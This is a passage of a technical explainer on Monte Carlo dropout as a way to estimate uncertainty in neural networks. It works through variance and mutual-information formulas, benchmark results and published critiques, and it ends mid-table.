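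Suppose five passes give 2.0, 2.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6, and the noise variance is 0.05. The mean is 2.2. The outputs differ from it by −0.2, 0.2, −0.4, 0 and 0.4, and the average of the squared differences is 0.08. Adding the noise variance gives a total variance of 0.13, or a standard deviation of 0.36.

Dividing the sum of squared differences by T − 1 instead of T would give a variance across passes of 0.10 and a total of 0.15. Dividing by T gives an estimate that is too low on average, because the outputs lie closer to their own mean than to the mean over all possible masks. The correction raises the variance across passes by 25 percent when T is 5 and by 1 percent when T is 100.

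The noise variance 1/τ can be computed from the weight decay λ using the identity τ = (1 − p)l²/(2Nλ) derived earlier. Gal and Ghahramani write p in place of 1 − p because their p is the probability of keeping a unit, so inserting a drop rate of 0.1 into their formula makes the precision nine times too small. In the example, this mistake would raise the noise variance from 0.05 to 0.45 and account for most of the reported uncertainty. The 2 in the formula disappears if the software's loss is the full mean squared error instead of half of it.

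Even with the right conventions, the identity gives a noise level that depends on the assumed prior length-scale l. Choosing τ by how well the predictions fit held-out data is more direct. Gal and Ghahramani did this in their main benchmark and used the identity only to compute the weight decay.

A single τ also assumes that all inputs are equally noisy. To relax this, a network can have a second output that predicts the noise variance at each input. If pass t predicts a noise variance of s_t², the total, as given by Valdenegro-Toro, is the mean of the variances plus the variance of the means:

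$$\mathrm{Var}[y^*] \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{y}_t - m)^2$$

If the five passes above predict noise variances of 0.03, 0.05, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.07, the total is again 0.13. Valdenegro-Toro warns that the noise term is valid only within the range of the training data, because the network learned it from those data.

The mean and variance can hide the shape of the distribution. If half of the outputs are close to 1 and the other half close to 3, the mean is about 2, which no pass predicted. Gal and Ghahramani expect distributions with several peaks, because each column of weights under q has two possible values. A histogram of the T outputs would show such peaks without extra forward passes.

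### Averaging over masks and running the network once

A prediction made with dropout off only approximates the mean m. In a network without nonlinear functions the two would be equal, because masking doesn't change any value on average and the masks of different layers are independent.

With dropout off, a ReLU unit that receives the difference between two units, each with a value of 1, outputs 0. Inverted dropout at a rate of 0.5 doubles the units that survive, so the difference is 0 if both survive or both drop out, 2 if only the first survives and −2 if only the second does. These four cases are equally likely, and the ReLU unit turns them into 0, 0, 2 and 0, so its mean output is 0.5.

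Softmax has a similar effect on classifiers. Suppose the gap between the scores of two classes comes from a single unit and is 3 with dropout off. The softmax then gives the leading class a probability of 0.95. At a drop rate of 0.5, the gap is 6 in half of the passes and 0 in the others, so the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.5, and their mean is 0.75. Averaging over masks can therefore make a prediction less confident even though the average gap is still 3.

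### Entropy and mutual information in classification

A classifier's output is already a list of probabilities, and the variance formula for regression does not suit it. The usual measure of uncertainty for such a list is its entropy, which is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and greatest when all classes are equally likely. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, set out three related quantities that the T passes can estimate. Let p_tk be the probability of class k in pass t, and p̄_k its mean over the passes. Then

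$$\underbrace{-\sum_k \bar{p}_k \log \bar{p}_k}_{\text{predictive entropy}} \;=\; \underbrace{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sum_k p_{tk}\log p_{tk}}_{\text{expected entropy}} \;+\; \text{mutual information}$$

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities and measures total uncertainty. Expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual passes and represents aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy. It measures how much we would learn about the weights by observing the true label of x*, so it represents epistemic uncertainty. If all plausible weights predict the same probabilities, observing the label does not help us choose between them, however uncertain the label is.

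The table compares three sets of passes for a two-class classifier. The mean probability is 0.5 in each, so all three have the same predictive entropy. Entropies use natural logarithms, so the maximum for two classes is log 2, or about 0.69.

| Probability of class 1 | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every pass | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 in half of the passes, 0.1 in the rest | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
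| 1 in half of the passes, 0 in the rest | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

A handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7 should produce the top row, because every good model of the data would give both digits substantial probability. An unfamiliar image should produce the bottom row if the network classifies it differently under different masks, each time with full confidence.

Because expected entropy cannot be negative, mutual information never exceeds predictive entropy. Smith and Gal note that this matters for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Searching for such an input often raises the probability of a wrong class, which lowers the predictive entropy and therefore the upper bound on mutual information.

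Many papers instead report the variance of the class probabilities over the passes. Smith and Gal explain why this often works. Replacing log p with its first-order expansion around 1, p − 1, reduces the formula for mutual information to the sum of the variances over the classes. In the middle row of the table, the sum is 0.32, close to the mutual information of 0.37. The approximation is much worse when the mean probability is near 0 or 1. If the probability alternates between 0.01 and 0.09 across passes, the sum of variances is 0.003 and the mutual information is 0.019.

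Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, tested measures of uncertainty in active learning, where a program chooses which images a person should label next. They started with 20 labelled handwritten digits and added the ten most uncertain images in each of 100 rounds. To reach an error of 5 percent, the network needed 295 added images with the variation ratio (1 minus the highest mean probability), 335 with mutual information, 355 with predictive entropy and 835 with random choice. It needed 695 with the mean standard deviation of the class probabilities, which suggests that the link between variance and mutual information is too loose to rely on.

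Mutual information had little advantage over predictive entropy in that test, and the variation ratio, which does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, did best, possibly because few handwritten digits are ambiguous and there was little aleatoric uncertainty to filter out. The results are averages of only three runs.

New ways of summarising the passes continue to appear. Hoblos, Dridi and colleagues (2026), in *Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, take the mean m and variance v of the predicted class's probability over 100 passes and match them to a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities. With K classes, their uncertainty score is

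$$u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \frac{m(1-m)}{v} - 1$$

With ten classes and a mean of 0.8, the score is 0.67 if the variance is 0.01 and 3.3 if the variance is 0.04. Like mutual information, it is zero when all passes agree, even if they all give a probability of 0.5.

Hoblos and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits. The median score was 0.33 on new digits and 19.19 on pictures of clothing. On digits with heavy added noise it was only 0.53, although accuracy had fallen from 99 percent to 10 percent, no better than guessing. The score was thus far better at detecting a change of subject than at detecting noise that made the network fail on digits.

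### The number of passes

With finitely many passes, the estimates depend on which masks the program draws. If the output has variance V over all masks, the mean estimated from T passes has a standard error of √(V/T). In the regression example, the corrected variance is 0.10, so the mean of 2.2 estimated from five passes has a standard error of 0.14.

The variance is harder to estimate. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-Level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, quote the standard formula for the sampling variance of the estimate V̂, with the divisor T − 1:

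$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat{V}] = \frac{1}{T}\left(\mu_4 - \frac{T-3}{T-1}\,V^2\right)$$

Here μ_4 is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean. If the outputs are normally distributed, μ_4 equals 3V² and the expression simplifies to 2V²/(T − 1). The relative standard error of the variance estimate is then √(2/(T − 1)), or 47 percent with 10 passes, 14 percent with 100 and 4.5 percent with 1,000. The relative errors for the standard deviation are roughly half as large. Reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many passes.

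Estimating the variance takes more passes when the output has rare, large deviations. Suppose the output has one value when a certain unit is present and another when it is dropped, and the drop rate is 0.1. The relative standard error of the variance estimate is then 86 percent with 10 passes and 27 percent with 100. With 10 passes, there is a 35 percent chance that the unit is never dropped, which makes the estimated variance zero.

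The mutual information estimate is also biased. With a single pass it is always zero, because there is no other pass to compare it with. With two passes in the bottom row of the table, the masks agree half the time, so the average estimate is 0.35 instead of 0.69. Because the bias shrinks as T grows, values computed with different numbers of passes are not directly comparable.

Published choices of T vary with the purpose. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth curves for the carbon dioxide data and considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. Ten passes may be enough to rank inputs roughly, but comparing two inputs whose variances differ by 20 percent takes several hundred. Every pass remains usable, so a program can start with a few and add more until the standard error is acceptable.

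More passes reduce only the sampling error. The estimate converges to the variance of the outputs under q, and any gap between q and the true posterior remains. In the ten-bump regression of the previous section, a million passes would still give no variance to a bump without data.

An experiment by Pim and Pryer illustrates this limit. They trained a dropout network on a physics problem whose target varied at random, with a mean and standard deviation known from theory. With T = 10,000 passes, the predicted means came close to the true ones, but the standard deviations still differed visibly, so the remaining error was not due to too small a T. The experiment does not measure the quality of the epistemic uncertainty, however, because the target's random variation was noise in the data, which the spread over masks is not meant to represent.

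### Multilevel Monte Carlo dropout

Pim and Pryer mainly wanted to reduce the computation needed for the passes. They used multilevel Monte Carlo, a technique from the simulation of physical systems. Simulating on a coarse grid takes less computation than on an accurate fine grid, but the results are systematically wrong. Multilevel Monte Carlo runs the coarse simulation many times and corrects its average with a few paired runs on both grids.

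In the dropout version, a level is the number of passes in one average. With levels of 4, 8 and 16, the program averages many four-pass means. It then adds the average difference between eight-pass and four-pass means, and the average difference between sixteen-pass and eight-pass means. Each longer mean reuses the masks of the shorter one it is paired with, which makes the differences less variable. The same construction works for the variance.

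For 1,000 passes, Pim and Pryer give an optimal division of about 83, 42 and 21 repetitions at the three levels. Their formulas give a total of 1,000 passes if every mean has its own masks and about 667 if the longer means reuse the masks of the shorter ones. This saving of one third is relative to a multilevel scheme without reuse. The experiments do not measure the gains over ordinary MC dropout for equal computation that the abstract reports. They confirm that sampling variance falls in proportion to 1/T and compare ways of dividing the passes among the levels.

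Ordinary MC dropout does better under the paper's formulas. For the division above, the paper's formula, which treats the levels as independent, gives the estimated mean a sampling variance of 0.009V. A plain average of 667 passes has a sampling variance of 0.0015V, one sixth as much. Corrections are useful when the level with the fewest passes has a systematic error, but the average of four passes has none because, as Pim and Pryer point out, its expected value is the mean over all masks. The expected correction is therefore zero, and the extra terms add only noise.

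Reusing masks across levels cannot reverse this result, because the multilevel estimate of the mean is a weighted average of independent passes, and equal weights minimize the variance of such an average. The best estimate of the predictive variance is likewise the ordinary sample variance of all the passes. It is therefore better to pool all 667 passes.

### The 2016 experiments

Gal and Ghahramani's main test of the estimates used ten regression datasets, with between 308 and 515,345 examples. They compared MC dropout with two methods that give each weight its own normal distribution: Alex Graves's 2011 variational method and Hernández-Lobato and Adams's 2015 probabilistic backpropagation. The dropout networks were small, with one hidden layer of 50 units, and the drop rates were only 0.05 or 0.005. For most datasets, Gal and Ghahramani averaged the results over 20 random splits into training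 and test data.

They reported two scores. The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the accuracy of the mean m, and lower is better. The test log-likelihood also depends on the uncertainty, and higher is better. For one test point it is

$$\log p(y^* \mid x^*, D) \approx \log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\frac{\tau}{2}(y^*-\hat{y}_t)^2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\log\tau$$

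This is the logarithm of the average density that the T passes assign to the true value. In the example with five passes and a noise variance of 0.05, the passes score −0.20 if the true value is 2.5, while a single prediction of 2.2 with the same noise scores −0.32. If the true value is 2.2, the scores are −0.02 and 0.58. Spread can therefore improve the score only when the mean is wrong.

The table gives the results for five of the ten datasets.

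| Dataset | RMSE, variational | RMSE, prob. backprop. | RMSE, MC dropout | Log-lik., variational | Log-lik., prob. backprop. | Log-lik., MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | −2.90 | −2.57 | −2.46 |
| Concrete strength | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 | −3.39 | −3.16 | −3.04 |
| Protein structure | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | −2.99 | −2.97 | −2.89 |
| Yacht hydrodynamics | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | −3.43 | −1.63 | −1.55 |
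| Year prediction | 9.034 | 8.879 | 8.849 | −3.622 | −3.603 | −3.588 |

MC dropout had the best log-likelihood on all ten datasets and the lowest RMSE on seven of them. Probabilistic backpropagation had a lower RMSE on the yacht data, and on the other two datasets all three methods had the same error to two decimals. Some of the differences are small. On the Boston data, the RMSE of MC dropout was 0.04 lower than that of probabilistic backpropagation, but each average had a standard error of almost 0.2.

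To separate the effect of dropout from that of the network and its training, a further run on the Boston data used the same network with a drop rate of zero. It had an RMSE of 3.07 and a log-likelihood of −2.59, already far better than the variational method and almost level with probabilistic backpropagation. Dropout improved the log-likelihood by 0.13, which means the geometric mean of the density at the true values was about 14 percent higher. The benchmark therefore supports a modest benefit from dropout on small datasets, part of which comes from better means rather than the spread. Because the test and training points were random samples from the same data, the benchmark provides little evidence about performance on unfamiliar inputs.

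In one demonstration with unfamiliar inputs, Gal and Ghahramani gave their digit classifier, which had a drop rate of 0.5 before its last layer, an image of a 1 at twelve increasing rotations. They ran 100 passes on each image. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the middle images, the scores of different classes overlapped across passes, and the probability of class 5 covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. They suggested that a system should refer such images to a person.

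Hoblos and colleagues rotated digits through 360 degrees in a similar test. Their score for a 4 fell from almost 14 when the digit was upside down to 2 when it was upright. A 0 kept a low score throughout, as it should, because it looks much the same at any angle. Both tests used hand-picked images, so they show how the spread can behave but not how often it behaves that way.

The other demonstration extrapolated the carbon dioxide measurements, using networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units and drop rates of 0.1 or 0.2. None of the networks continued the yearly cycle beyond the data. The ReLU network's mean was as wrong with MC dropout as with dropout off, and the growing standard deviation was the only sign of the error. The tanh network's spread was so small that Gal and Ghahramani drew bands of eight standard deviations, instead of the usual two, to make it visible. In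 the tanh networks, drop rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave different uncertainties early in training but almost identical ones at the end.

Gal and Ghahramani also used single masks without computing any moments. They trained an agent in a simulated world that rewarded it for touching red circles and avoiding green ones. Before each action, the agent ran one stochastic forward pass to predict the value of every option and chose the option with the highest prediction. This is Thompson sampling, which explores more where the predictions vary more. After an initial period of random moves, the agent reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training. An epsilon-greedy agent, which sometimes moves at random and otherwise takes the option it rates best, needed 175 batches. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches. Gal and Ghahramani attribute this to its continued random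 choices, whereas the epsilon-greedy agent no longer explored at that stage.

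## Whether the variance reflects what the model does not know

An exact posterior variance shrinks as data accumulate and grows where data are missing. It does not depend on arbitrary settings, such as the units of the target or a drop rate. For example, if we estimate an unknown constant from N measurements with noise variance σ² and a very broad prior, its posterior variance is σ²/N. Doubling N halves it, noisier measurements raise it, and adding 100 to every measurement leaves it unchanged.

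Ian Osband used this problem to criticise MC dropout in a 2016 workshop paper. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected Osband's formula for the optimal weights and tested the result on trained networks. Below, "variance" means the variance over masks, excluding the 1/τ term for observation noise.

### Estimating a constant with one layer

Verdoja and Kyrki's network has no input. Its output is a sum of K weights, each with its own mask entry z_k, which is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise:

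$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k w_k$$

Training minimises the mean squared error on the data y_1, …, y_n, whose average is ȳ. The scatter of the data around ȳ adds the same amount to the error whatever the weights are, so training in effect minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\bar y)^2\big] = p(1-p)\sum_k w_k^2 + \Big((1-p)\sum_k w_k - \bar y\Big)^2$$

For a given sum of the weights, the first term is smallest when all of them have the same value w. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

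$$w = \frac{\bar y}{K(1-p)+p}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[f] = \frac{K\,p(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-p)+p\big)^2}$$

The variance contains the average of the data but neither their number nor their scatter.

Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with K = 500 on two datasets of 3,200 random numbers, both with a mean of 10 but with standard deviations of 1 and 10. At a drop rate of 0.2, the weight should be 10/400.2 = 0.025 and the variance 500 × 0.16 × 0.025² = 0.050. The table compares their results with σ²/N, the exact posterior variance under a broad prior.

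| Drop rate | Standard deviation of the data | Variance by the formula | Measured variance | Exact posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

The measured variances are all somewhat higher than the formula's. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute this to sampling noise, but they used a million passes, which should estimate the variance to within about 0.1 percent. A likelier cause is that training on noisy data left the 500 weights slightly unequal, which raises the sum of their squares. The scatter of the data therefore has a small effect on the dropout variance. At a drop rate of 0.2, data with ten times the standard deviation raised the dropout variance by a factor of 1.3, while the exact posterior variance rises by a factor of 100. Changing the drop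 rate from 0.2 to 0.5 more than tripled the dropout variance, although the drop rate does not affect how well the data determine the constant.

Under the formula, the variance also depends on the width of the network and the size of the target. For large K, the variance is about pȳ²/(K(1 − p)), so doubling the number of weights halves it, and the standard deviation is proportional to ȳ. With 500 weights and a drop rate of 0.2, the standard deviation is 2.2 percent of the predicted value. A prediction of 20 degrees Celsius would have a standard deviation of 0.45 degrees, but if the same temperature were expressed as 293 kelvin, the standard deviation would be 6.6 kelvin.

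Adding a bias term to the output removes this dependence, but the network can then store ȳ in the bias, which has no mask, and set every weight to zero. The variance then becomes zero however few or noisy the data are.

To test whether these effects survive in larger networks, Verdoja and Kyrki trained a nonlinear network with several layers on 32,000 examples of functions of one variable. When the data were a noisy constant with a mean of 0.5, the variance vanished if the network had an output bias. Without one, the variance was the same at every input and larger at a drop rate of 0.5 than at 0.2. On noiseless functions, also without an output bias, the variance rose and fell with the function's value, although the network had dense, exact data everywhere. They add that nonlinear layers after the last dropout layer can weaken this effect. Their experiments did not vary the number of examples,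 so the claim that the variance does not depend on sample size rests on theory.

### More data

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), proved that, for any architecture, duplicating the dataset does not change the output distribution that dropout training leads to. The training loss is an average over the examples plus a penalty on the weights. Copying every example a hundred times changes neither part, so the best weights stay the same and so does the variance over masks. In exact Bayesian inference, the copies would count as new measurements and the posterior would become much narrower.

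Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer call their lemma "somewhat contrived", because real data rarely consist of copies. It also assumes a fixed weight decay. Foong and colleagues point out that a fixed prior requires the weight decay coefficient to fall as the dataset grows, in line with the formula λ = (1 − p)l²/(2τN) derived earlier. In the one-layer network, this changes the optimal weight to

$$w = \frac{\bar y}{K(1-p)+p+l^2/(\tau N)}$$

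More data shrink the last term of the denominator, so the weight grows, and the variance grows slightly with it. The correct weight decay therefore does not reduce the variance.

Defenders of MC dropout reply that the drop rate should be fitted to the data too. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, Gal analysed this for Bayesian linear regression, where all the quantities have formulas, by treating the drop rate as an adjustable part of q. The entropy term H in the KL divergence pushes the rate towards 0.5, while the likelihood pushes it towards zero. Only the likelihood grows with the number of examples, so as examples are added the best drop rate tends to zero and q collapses to a single point. This is correct in the limit, since the exact posterior also narrows to a point.

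The speed of the collapse matters as well. Consider a single weight whose input is always 1, with a noise variance and a prior variance of 1, and suppose that the N observations average 1. Setting the derivative of Gal's objective to zero gives a drop rate of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(\tfrac{N^2}{2(N+1)}\big)}$$

With N = 2 observations, the fitted rate is 0.34 and the variance of the weight is 0.10, while the exact posterior variance, 1/(N + 1), is 0.33. With 10 observations, the rate is 0.01 and the variance is 0.009, while the exact value is 0.091. With 20, the variance is below 0.0001, while the exact value is 0.048. Fitting the rate replaces a variance that never shrinks with one that shrinks exponentially, which is much too fast. A single weight is an extreme case, because in practice all the units of a layer usually share one rate. But it illustrates a caution from Osband, Aslanides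 and Cassirer that fitting the rate does not guarantee how quickly the approximation converges or how close it is to exact inference.

The ELBO is also not always a good guide to the drop rate. Gal trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units at several drop rates. When he assumed a noise precision of 50, the rates with a higher ELBO also had a higher test log-likelihood. With a precision of 10, the ELBO was higher at a drop rate of 0.5 than without dropout, but the test log-likelihood was lower. One of his explanations is that the bound is too loose in some networks. *Concrete Dropout*, a later paper by Gal, Hron and Kendall, learns the rate by gradient descent instead of searching over rates.

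Some evidence suggests that the drop rate matters less than the one-layer formula implies. In their carbon dioxide experiment, Gal and Ghahramani found almost the same uncertainty at drop rates of 0.1 and 0.2 once their tanh networks had converged, whereas under the formula the variance is 2.25 times larger at 0.2. They suggested that the moments of a dropout network converge to those of the Gaussian process it approximates. A deep network can in principle offset a higher drop rate by spreading its computation over more units, which the one-layer network already does as evenly as possible. However, the finding comes from a single small dataset, and the variance of Verdoja and Kyrki's nonlinear network did change with the rate. Training a network at two drop rates directly tests how much its uncertainty depends on the rate.

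### Gaps between clusters of data

In a gap between two clusters of training data, the variance should be larger than at the clusters. As the comparison of q with the exact posterior showed, a ReLU network with one hidden layer and dropout on its hidden units cannot achieve this, because its variance is convex. If h_k(x) is the value of hidden unit k and μ_k its output weight, independent masks give

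$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = p(1-p)\sum_k \mu_k^2\,h_k(x)^2$$

Each squared term is convex, and so is their sum.

A network can compute |x| from two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), each with an output weight of 1 before masking. At a drop rate of 0.1, the variance of its output is 0.09x². If the data cluster around −1 and 1, the variance is 0.09 at the clusters and zero halfway between them, where there are no data.

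Foong and colleagues checked this restriction numerically by training a network with 50 hidden units to match a target variance that peaked in the middle, without using the ELBO. The closest fit with MC dropout had an almost constant variance, too low near the peak and too high away from it.

Convexity alone does not show that a variance is wrong, since the exact posterior variance in ordinary linear regression is also convex. It is wrong here because the exact posterior of the ReLU network has a higher variance in the gap. Dropout's variance is restricted to be convex because the masks are independent. If the output weights were correlated, negative covariances could cancel the variance at the clusters and leave it high between them. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) directly compares independent and correlated weights, using normal distributions over the output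 weights and a fixed hidden layer. The variance was convex with independent weights but rose in the gap with a full covariance matrix.

With two hidden layers, MC dropout can represent almost any variance function, but training does not usually find a suitable one. Foong and colleagues measured this on a two-dimensional problem with two clusters of data. At 300 points along a line through the clusters, they divided the standard deviation of a Gaussian process, the limit of an infinitely wide network, by that of MC dropout. Between the clusters the ratio was often around 10, so MC dropout was far too confident there. At the clusters it was somewhat below 1, so MC dropout was too uncertain where it had data. Adding layers did not help, and experiments with five input variables gave similar results.

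They also tested whether this affects decisions, using a naval propulsion dataset with 14 input variables and 11,934 examples. Most of the variation in the dataset lies along one direction, so many points lie between others. Each method started with five random examples, then 50 times added the example with the highest predictive variance. The table gives the resulting RMSE, averaged over 20 runs. The targets have a standard deviation of 1, so always predicting zero would give an RMSE of about 1.

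| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, highest variance | Gaussian process, random choice | MC dropout, highest variance | MC dropout, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing examples by variance cut the Gaussian process's error to a third or less. With MC dropout, the same method tripled the error with one hidden layer and made little difference with more layers. The dropout variance did not fall at clusters from which the program had already taken many examples, so the program kept choosing from them and missed other clusters entirely.

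The Gaussian process also did much better than the dropout networks when examples were chosen at random, so the two methods differ in more than their variances. But comparing each method with its own random baseline tests only the variance. MC dropout did much better in the active learning experiment with handwritten digits described earlier, which used a classifier and other measures of uncertainty.

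### Comparisons with a Gaussian process and a sampled network

A more direct check is to fit a model to data from a known function, leaving a deliberate gap in the inputs. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) did this early on in an appendix to *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, using 20 noisy points from a wavy function of one variable, with no inputs between 0.6 and 0.8. In the gap, the mean from dropout moved far outside the range of the data, and the individual passes gave spiky curves. Where there were data, the spread was almost zero. They preferred the bootstrap, which trains each network on a different random resample of the data, and got reasonable uncertainty from 50 such networks. They showed only one example of dropout's output and said they had first suspected a fault in their own implementation.

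Djupskås and colleagues ran a more systematic version in December 2025. Their function was a sine wave plus a random quadratic:

$$f(x) = \sin(4x) + r_0 + r_1 x + (r_2 + \tfrac{1}{2})x^2$$

The three coefficients r_0, r_1 and r_2 were drawn from a standard normal distribution. Inputs ranged from −1.3 to 1.3, and the training data left out everything between −0.5 and 0.5. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a drop rate of 0.15. It was compared with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network whose weights were sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo.

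The confidence intervals of the Gaussian process and the sampled network widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while those of MC dropout had nearly the same width everywhere. The dropout variance rose with the noisier data, contrary to the one-layer formula, but it was still about as large near the data as in the gap. In a two-dimensional problem with a hole in the training data, the dropout network's variance was again constant, although its errors inside the hole were large.

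The results also depended on the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights. Over 100 seeds, the mean squared error averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156, so some networks made much larger errors than others trained in the same way. These figures measure only the accuracy of the mean prediction. The variance was consistently flat across the four seeds compared.

When Djupskås and colleagues combined the predictions of networks trained from different seeds, uncertainty was higher in the gap and at the edges, as expected, because separately trained networks agree near the data and disagree elsewhere. The shape of the uncertainty came even closer to that of the Bayesian methods when they trained the networks without dropout. This suggests that the improvement came from repeated training, as in a deep ensemble, and that the masks contributed little. Training several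 networks also removes the main advantage of MC dropout, which is that it needs only one.

The study was limited to small problems with one or two input variables, a single drop rate and one type of dropout network. The sampled network had tanh units while the dropout network had ReLU units, so the comparison changed the model as well as the method of inference. The Gaussian process assumed a smooth function, which suited the target well. The study compared variances mostly by eye. Gal recommends large networks for MC dropout because they can fit the data in more ways and so tend to be more uncertain far from it, and 32 units per layer is small by that standard. Djupskås and colleagues write that rejecting the method fully would take further experiments. Still, their results agree with those of Foong and colleagues, who used 50 units per layer and up to several layers. They differ from the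 carbon dioxide experiment, in which a ReLU network with 1,024 units per layer became more uncertain as it extrapolated.

### Ranking and calibration

A variance of the wrong size can still be useful for ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, which is all an application needs if it sends its least certain predictions to a person. An application that reports an interval or a probability also needs calibration. If the standard deviations of a set of predictions are all a tenth of the typical error at each input, they rank the inputs perfectly but are badly calibrated. If every input has the same standard deviation, equal to the overall RMSE, intervals may contain the right proportion of targets on average, but the standard deviations cannot identify the risky inputs.

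Calibration is easier to repair, because multiplying all the variances by a constant chosen on held-out data can correct their average size. This doesn't change their order, so it cannot turn a flat variance into one that rises in a gap in the training data. In classification, temperature scaling has a similar limit, because it applies the same temperature to every input. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) make this point about medical images in *Confidence–Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*. They also note that nothing in Bayesian deep learning ensures that uncertainty is low for correct predictions and high for wrong ones. Their method adds a training penalty for confident errors and for uncertain correct answers.

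In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) give evidence that MC dropout can rank errors usefully. They studied knowledge tracing, which predicts from a student's past answers whether the next one will be correct. Using data from a mathematics platform, they applied MC dropout to three existing types of network, one recurrent and two based on attention. They then sorted the predictions by variance and set aside the most uncertain 20 percent for a teacher.

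Accuracy on the predictions that were not deferred was 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher than on the full set. The deferred fifth had an error rate 1.45 to 1.60 times that of the rest, so it contained 27 to 29 percent of all errors, compared with 20 percent for a random fifth. The variance reflected more than question difficulty. When Mitton and colleagues divided the questions into four groups by difficulty, the deferred predictions had a higher error rate than the others in every group, and among the hardest questions it was 2.3 to 2.5 times as high. Predictions for weaker students were not deferred more often.

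The baseline was item response theory, a standard statistical model that predicts an answer from the student's ability and the properties of the question. Deferring the predictions that were most ambiguous under this model improved a measure of how well the network separates right from wrong answers by 0.41 to 0.46 percentage points, compared with 2.0 to 2.4 points when deferring by dropout variance.

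The study did not compare the variance with the network's own predicted probability, which is closely related to it and needs no extra passes. A network with two possible outcomes converts a score into a probability q, and a small change in the score changes q in proportion to q(1 − q). If the masks spread the scores equally for every input, the standard deviation of the probability would still be 2.8 times as large at q = 0.5 as at q = 0.9. Predictions near 0.5 are also the ones most often wrong, so deferring by variance could work well even if the masks gave no information about the model's knowledge. Mitton and colleagues name a temperature-scaled softmax and a deep ensemble as natural further baselines.

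Mitton and colleagues also regressed the mutual information on question difficulty, student ability, the ambiguity estimated by item response theory and the student's experience of the topic. These factors explained at most 3.8 percent of the variation in a linear model and 10 to 23 percent in a flexible one. Mitton and colleagues interpret the rest as epistemic uncertainty specific to each architecture. But facts about students and questions would also fail to explain variation caused by which units the masks happen to disrupt, so the regression cannot separate the two.

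## What uniform random masks do to the features a network needs

A trained network's outputs can vary widely across masks even where the data clearly determine the right answer, because removing units damages the computation. The damage depends on which units are removed, and MC dropout removes them at random, regardless of what they do.

An unstructured perturbation is a mask that sets each unit to zero independently with the same probability p in every layer and for every input, so P(m_{lj} = 0) = p, where m_{lj} is the mask entry of unit j in layer l. Dropout with one rate throughout a network fits this definition, while dropout with a separate rate for each layer fits it only within each layer. A critical feature is an activation that the prediction depends on and that no other unit duplicates. Unstructured perturbation removes it as often as an activation that does not affect the prediction.

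Several papers criticize uniform random masks as too crude. Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *Rate-In*, object to "static" dropout rates because they may disrupt critical features in one place and add too little noise in another. Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, require a perturbation to be "tolerable", meaning that it barely increases the prediction error. For image networks, *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Monte-Carlo Frequency Dropout* (2025) compares dropout to impulse noise, which corrupts isolated pixels and leaves their neighbours intact.

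### Concentrated and spread-out contributions

The simplest case is a linear output unit that reads one masked layer. Let h_j be the value of unit j, w_j the stored weight that connects it to the output, and c_j = w_j h_j its contribution. With inverted dropout and a bias b, the output is

$$f = b + \sum_j \frac{m_j}{1-p}\,c_j$$

A masked value has a variance of p/(1 − p) times its square, and the masks are independent, so the variances of the terms add:

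$$\mathrm{Var}[f] = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$$

At a drop rate of 0.1, the variance is one ninth of the sum of the squared contributions. The table gives the result for four networks that all predict 1 with dropout off.

| Contributions | Variance at p = 0.1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
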